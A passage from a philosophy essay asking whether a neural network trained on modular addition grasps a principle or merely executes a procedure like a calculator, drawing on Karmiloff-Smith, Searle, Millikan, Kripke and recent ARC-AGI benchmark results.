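|---|---|
| Implicit | Carry out the procedure, but only as a whole |
| Explicit 1 | Use and recombine its parts, without being aware of them |
| Explicit 2 | Be aware of the knowledge, without having words for it |
| Explicit 3 | Put the knowledge into words |

One of Karmiloff-Smith's examples is balancing blocks on a narrow bar, where some blocks have a weight hidden in one end. Children of about four do well by feeling which way each block tips. Children of about six place every block at its middle, fail with the weighted ones and insist that these can't balance. By about eight, children succeed again. She argues that the six-year-olds have formed a theory that things balance in the middle, and that they trust it over what they feel. They know something the four-year-olds don't, although they perform worse.

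In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that a genuine thinker must be able to redescribe its own knowledge, and that simple neural networks can't. A network's knowledge lies in the same weights that do the processing, so the network can use it only by running. The knowledge is *in* the system but is not knowledge *to* the system. Any description of what the network has learned comes from researchers who analyse it from outside.

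This fits the adding network. Nanda's team had to analyse its weights to discover the five frequencies, and the network does not use their discovery, so its circuit is at the implicit level. The argument is less secure for language models, since GPT-3.5 could define, invert and combine functions after training only on input-output pairs. That looks a little like redescription, although the model may only have matched the examples with a function it had already learned.

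The philosopher David Bourget makes a stronger demand in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017). He distinguishes believing something from grasping it. A person who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without fully grasping it. On one theory, she lacks some of the right inferences, and on another, she lacks the right conscious experience. Bourget argues that the second is more plausible.

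If he is right, no amount of stating, reporting or revising would be enough by itself. But his example works because red has a look, which the person has never experienced. It is harder to name the experience someone would need to grasp that 126 steps are one lap and 13 more. A feeling of insight can't be that experience, because people have it about wrong ideas too. The six-year-olds were sure about the blocks. We also can't check whether a network is conscious, so requiring consciousness would not settle the dispute about the network.

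### What people can't report

Any requirement that a system have access to its own method has to allow for how little access people have to theirs. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who heard about situations like these gave much the same explanations as the people in them. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what causes what.

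Claude's answer about carrying the one is very similar. If grasping a principle required a true report of one's own processing, people would grasp very few. An accountant who remembers that 36 + 59 is 95 but says she carried the one still understands carrying. Such a report isn't sufficient either. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could list the rules that had led it to a conclusion, and a calculator that printed each of its steps would understand no more than it does now.

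Speakers can follow grammatical rules they can't state. English speakers end "cats" with an *s* sound and "dogs" with a *z* sound, and they do the same with invented words, but few could say that the choice depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate in the sound before the ending. Skill therefore doesn't require access to the rule. Grasping a principle might still require it, since a defender of the access condition can say that these speakers follow the rule tacitly without grasping it.

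There are better reasons not to require a system to put its method into words. A child at Karmiloff-Smith's second level can take a procedure apart and use the pieces before she can describe them. If Clara, who counts laps round a circle, could no longer speak, she could still draw a circle with 114 places and find the right answer on it.

These objections don't apply to revising a method. To carry at 60 instead of 10, a person needs to know what carrying is for, so that she can see which step to change when the reason for it changes. She doesn't need to know how her brain retrieves 6 + 9 = 15. Queloz and Beckmann observe that people who try to explain something they half remember, such as Kepler's laws, often find that they have only fragments, which they then test and revise with pen and paper until they fit together. This requires having the parts of the method available to work on, but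 no special insight into one's own mind.

Revising a method takes more than applying it to similar cases, since a fixed method can do that. The system must also make the revision itself. We can edit the modulus in a calculator's program, and a training program can produce a new network for sums modulo 114, but in both cases we are the ones who understand what needs to change. The calculator and the adding network therefore fail this condition, and it is fair to require it of them.

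The evidence on language models is mixed. GPT-3.5's ability to invert functions counts in their favour, and Llama's trouble with months past the end of the year counts against them. A better test than asking a model how it adds would be to describe a planet with 26-hour days, ask what time it will be 30 hours after 20:00, and see whether the model changes the right step.

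## Learned or built in: the network and the calculator

The adding network and the pocket calculator meet the conditions considered so far about equally well. Neither can give reasons, recognise a sum in another form or change its own method. But the network learned its method in training, while engineers built the calculator's in. If that difference is why the network grasps a principle and the calculator only executes a procedure, it answers the parity objection.

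### How a calculator adds

Pantsar (2023), in *Developing Artificial Human-Like Arithmetical Intelligence (and Why)*, explains that calculators store no addition or multiplication tables. They work out every result by running algorithms that people wrote on binary numbers. Most people use both memory and calculation, recalling 9 × 9 but working out 11 × 11.

Binary notation uses only the digits 0 and 1, and its columns are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on. The number 3 is 11, meaning one 2 and one 1. To add, a calculator uses a chain of small circuits, the full adders, with one for each column. A full adder receives the two digits in its column and the carry from the column to the right. It writes a 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and it carries a 1 if at least two of them are. This is how the chain adds 3 + 3:

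| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2s | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last carry goes into the 4s column, so the result is 110, which is 6. (Many pocket calculators keep each decimal digit in its own group of four binary digits, which requires an extra correction.)

If the chain has only two columns and the last carry is dropped, the machine shows 10, which is binary for 2. That is wrong for ordinary addition but right for addition modulo 4. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) note in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* that wrapping round like this is standard in digital hardware. So a calculator's circuit can do modular addition just because it has a limited number of columns.

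Few people think this chain understands addition. One reason is that it can do so little. Pantsar says that arithmetic is much more than calculating, and that mathematicians are mostly interested in proving theorems about all the natural numbers. But the network can't prove theorems either, so this reason applies to both. Two other reasons might apply to the calculator alone: someone else worked out its method, and its digits mean something only to us.

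### Typing in the weights

The difference between the network and the calculator can't be that only one is a neural network. Kratsios and colleagues proved that a systematic procedure can convert essentially any circuit into a neural network by replacing each gate with a few neurons. On a digital computer, the network computes exactly what the circuit does.

A full adder, for example, needs only three neurons that replace negative values with zero. Let *s* be the number of 1s among its three inputs. The neurons output *s*, *s* − 1 and *s* − 2, or zero where these are negative. The second output minus the third is the carry, and the first minus twice the carry is the digit to write. If all three inputs are 1, the neurons output 3, 2 and 1, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 1. With enough of these neurons, we could turn a calculator's adder into a neural network without any training.

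Researchers also build transformers this way. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that translates a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers already know what a compiled network does, so it is meant for testing methods of finding out what networks do. Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The contest has one category for weights that a general training method learned from data and another for weights that people worked out themselves.

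For modular addition, we can compare learned and written weights directly. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for the weights of a network with one layer of neurons that square their input. Each neuron has a frequency, which sets *w* as before, and two phases, φ and ψ, chosen at random. Its weight for the first number, *n*, is cos(*wn* + φ), and its weight for the second, *m*, is cos(*wm* + ψ). Its output weight for a candidate answer *q* is cos(*wq* + φ + ψ).

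As in the analysis by He and colleagues, squaring the total produces a wave in *n* + *m*, here with the phase φ + ψ. The output weight has the same phase, so the phases cancel and the neurons' contributions add up at the right answer. The unwanted terms keep leftover phases and nearly cancel one another when there are enough neurons.

Gromov's trained networks learned almost the same solution, with some noise. They reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needed, because training can adjust each phase, while the formula's phases are random. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar agreement for sums of four numbers modulo 11.

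*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) presents a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that gives a mathematical reason to expect this. The theorem covers networks that separate right answers from wrong ones by the widest possible margin. With a modulus of 113 and at least 448 neurons that square their input, every such network must consist of single-frequency waves whose phases match in this way, and must use all 56 frequencies. Morwani's team assumed a non-standard penalty on the size of the weights, as He and colleagues point out, so the theorem doesn't describe ordinary training exactly.

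Suppose training produces a network whose weights are exactly those the formula gives for some choice of phases. Someone who has never seen that network happens to choose the same phases, calculates the weights in a spreadsheet and types them into a second network. The two networks have identical weights.

### Does history matter at all?

One position is that it doesn't matter whether a network learned the algorithm or had it built in, because the two networks can do exactly the same things. The same damage would cause the same errors in both, and both would fail the same questions about missing numbers. If somebody lost the labels on the two files, nobody could tell from the weights which was which, so it is odd to think that one network grasps the principle and the other doesn't.

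However, some properties depend on a thing's history. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in who printed it. Other properties, such as being waterproof, depend only on a thing's present state. Grasping a principle might be like being genuine currency, so the fact that no test can tell the networks apart doesn't prove that their history is irrelevant. Anyone who thinks grasping depends on history has to explain why, and the most promising approach is to appeal to meaning.

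### What the symbols mean, and to whom

In Searle's Chinese room, the man's replies mean something only to the people outside. Philosophers call this derived meaning because it comes from the people who use the symbols, as a road sign's meaning does. Searle's critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that even if the man memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he would still not understand Chinese.

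A calculator's symbols seem to have only derived meaning. Suppose its engineers use a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. If we read the voltages the other way round, each input 11 becomes 00 and the result 110 becomes 001. The circuit that computed 3 + 3 = 6 now computes 0 + 0 = 1, and in general it computes the sum of two numbers plus one. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct.

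Searle's argument treats the calculator and both networks alike, because it denies that running a program is ever enough for understanding. Dretske and the philosopher Ruth Millikan left more room for a difference between them. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. For Dretske, the strip has the function of indicating temperature only because engineers gave it that function. In an animal, by contrast, an internal state may reliably accompany some kind of food, and learning may then give that state control over the animal's behaviour *because* it accompanies the food. The state then has a function that no outsider assigned, and it means something for the animal.

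Millikan's account bases function on selection. The function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Learning can also select states for their effects. Beckmann and Queloz report that Mollo and Millière (2025) extend this idea to language models. On this view, training keeps the internal states that help produce good predictions, so these states acquire functions, and a model can apply them correctly or incorrectly.

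On this view, the angle for 55 in the trained network has the function of representing 55, because training kept it for helping the network add correctly. In the typed network and the calculator, any function comes from the people who made them. This seems to be the difference a defender of the network needs.

But it applies to too many systems. Training also shaped the networks that only memorised their sums, so their states would have functions too, and nobody thinks those networks grasped a principle. A calculator can also have the right kind of history. In Papailiopoulos's contest, evolutionary search counts as training. A search program that tried millions of arrangements of gates and kept the ones that added correctly could have found the chain of full adders. A calculator built that way would not seem any more likely to understand addition than an ordinary one.

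Training also doesn't determine which number a symbol stands for. Suppose we read every symbol in the network as double its usual value, modulo 113. Then 55 becomes 110, 71 becomes 29 and 13 becomes 26. The sum 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 110 + 29 = 26, which is also true. Every sum in the table stays true in this way, for any multiplier from 1 to 112. The network receives only the symbols, so training would have produced the same weights under any of these 112 readings, and "55" means 55 only because we read it that way.

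A defender can reply that the principle doesn't depend on the labels, since a whole lap changes nothing under any of these readings. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the network's states mean particular numbers for the network.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the usual test of theories that make meaning depend on history. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and seems to greet Davidson's friends and write philosophy. Davidson held that the copy doesn't recognise these friends, since it has never met them, and that its words have no meaning because it didn't learn them in a setting that could give them any.

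Dretske and Millikan accept similar consequences. Millikan doesn't think imaginary cases like this count against her theory, because she aims to explain what functions and thoughts actually are, much as chemists explain what water is. She isn't trying to match everything we would say about accidents that don't actually happen.

Davidson is right about words like "remember", since Swampman can't remember a friend he has never met, however vivid the impression. But it is much harder to believe that he doesn't understand why 55 + 71 gives 13. If we asked him about a circle of 114 places or a day of 26 hours, he would answer and explain as well as Davidson would have. It would be strange if he could do everything we do with the principle and still lack it.

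Unlike Swampman, the typed network had a maker who knew what the weights were for. But the same difficulty arises if we train it on the table it already gets right and the updates from the training examples exactly cancel weight decay, so that no weight changes. On some versions of the selection theory, a state has its function because selection keeps it in place. Then, after enough of this training, the network's states would mean something for the network, although nothing in it had changed.

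I would expect most people to find this harder to accept than the claim that both networks grasp the principle or neither does.

### What counts as a mistake

If a symbol has a meaning, it must be possible to use it wrongly. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means *plus* by "plus", and not a strange function that matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 for larger ones. He argued that pointing to a machine that embodies the right rule doesn't settle the matter.

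A machine is finite, so it can add numbers only up to some size, while addition is defined for numbers of any size. An eight-digit calculator might show an error for 99,999,999 + 1. Machines also break down, as when a gear slips or a wire melts. We say that a broken calculator is still an adding machine, but adds badly. Yet if someone had designed it to give exactly those answers, it would be working properly. For Kripke, what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, so we can't determine it from the physical machine alone.

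For example, when our two-column adder gives 2 for 3 + 3, it has either added wrongly or correctly added modulo 4, depending only on its purpose.

We judge a trained network's answers by what we know it was supposed to learn, though training may seem to give it a standard that no designer has to state. In the experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues, 10% of the training answers were random, and with strong weight decay the network stopped reproducing them. Suppose the data had 40 as the answer to 55 + 71, and the finished network gives 13. Training had pushed the network towards 40, but we call 13 correct because we know that the table was supposed to be addition.

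A selection theorist can reasonably reply that the circuit's function is to add, because it survived by getting the other 90% of the sums right. However, "add, except in these cases" describes the training answers more accurately than "add" does. The theorist must therefore choose "add" because it is simpler, and Kripke would ask what in the network's history makes the simpler description the right one.

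### Credit for finding the method

Perhaps understanding is an achievement, and the credit should go to whoever found the method. Some philosophers compare knowledge to an archer's shot, which is an achievement only if the arrow hits the target because of the archer's skill and not a gust of wind. On this view, the calculator's engineers deserve the credit for its sums, and Gromov deserves the credit for those of the typed network.

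The trained network's case is less clear. Its success wasn't just luck, since He et al. report that the wave pattern appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights. We can't always credit the researchers either, because Gromov's networks also learned to multiply modulo 97, and he had no formula for that.

The training process is the best candidate for having found the algorithm. The weights didn't search for it, and the program that adjusted them isn't part of the finished network, so the network deserves no more credit for the discovery than an eye does for having evolved.

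Understanding a method also does not require having discovered it. Clara, who counts laps round a circle, probably learned to do so from a teacher, and almost everything people understand in mathematics was discovered by someone else. Nor does having discovered something guarantee that one still understands it, since a mathematician may forget a proof she once invented.

A defender might make the weaker demand that the learner do some of the work herself, as Clara did when she connected the circle to the sums. That is reasonable to ask of a pupil, but it is hard to say what would count as the network's own work when the training program made every change.

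### Training as a kind of design

One can also argue that the engineers designed the network's method through their training choices. They chose the layout, the examples and usually the weight decay, and they supplied a table that follows a principle. Gromov points out that a network couldn't generalise on the overwhelming majority of possible tables, because their entries are effectively random.

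Designing something doesn't always require knowing how it works, so the network may count as designed even though nobody programmed it to use cosines and Nanda's team had to analyze its workings to discover that it did. Dog breeders shaped the sheepdog for generations without knowing anything about genes. They chose which traits to keep, much as the measure of error determines what is kept in training.

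There are intermediate cases between writing a network's weights and learning them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers convert compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. They use further training to make swaps of internal states have the same effects in the new network as in the compiled one. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and colleagues worked in the other direction, restricting training so that it could produce only transformers that can be converted into readable programs.

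| How the weights arise | What people supply | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Every weight | Nothing |
| Compiled program | The program | Nothing |
| Compiled program, then conversion by training | The program | The final weights |
| Training restricted to readable programs | The examples and the permitted forms of program | The program |
| Ordinary training | The examples and the network's layout | The algorithm |

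If a built-in method rules out grasping, we have to say where in this table grasping becomes possible. The most natural place is between the third and fourth rows, where training starts to supply the algorithm, but that line separates systems by who thought of the method, which is the question of credit again.

### Could it discover another principle?

We may care about discovery for a different reason. If a pupil works out for herself why whole laps make no difference, we expect her to work out other things too, because she still has whatever enabled her to make the discovery.

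The trained network's past discovery doesn't make it any better at discovering things than an identical network whose weights were typed in. The weights stay fixed when either network runs, so neither can discover anything new without further training. If both got the same further training, they would change in the same way, because they start from the same weights. (Some training programs keep running averages from earlier steps, but these aren't part of the network.)

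Beckmann and Queloz accept that the circuit is frozen, and call what it has *crystallised* understanding. They contrast this with *fluid* understanding, the ability to find an unfamiliar principle while running and apply it at once. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between using what one has learned and solving new problems.

Their main test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that blue squares fall until they hit a red one. Beckmann and Queloz wrote that such tasks are intuitive for people but typically harder for language models.

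Scores from 2026 have made that remark out of date. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A third version, which replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, was much harder for models at first. When that version launched in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people had solved all 135 games and that no leading model had scored above 0.37%.

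These low scores partly reflect the scoring method. The test divides the number of moves a person needs by the number the model needs, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%, even if it finishes the level. Still, scores rose quickly under the same rules. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September in the organisation's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

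Scores depend heavily on the test's set-up. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by keeping its reasoning and summarising older material. A model can't build a theory of an unfamiliar game if it loses its reasoning after each move, so some of the early failures may have been due more to the test than to the models.

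High scores don't prove that the understanding is fluid, either. Developers knew the format of the games by the time they trained Opus 5, and could have trained it on similar ones. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect they did. On a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, which looks more like recognition than discovery. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

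Even so, when a model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, it does so while running, without anyone adjusting its weights, and can use them for its next move. The adding network found its algorithm during training, before the finished network answered its first sum.
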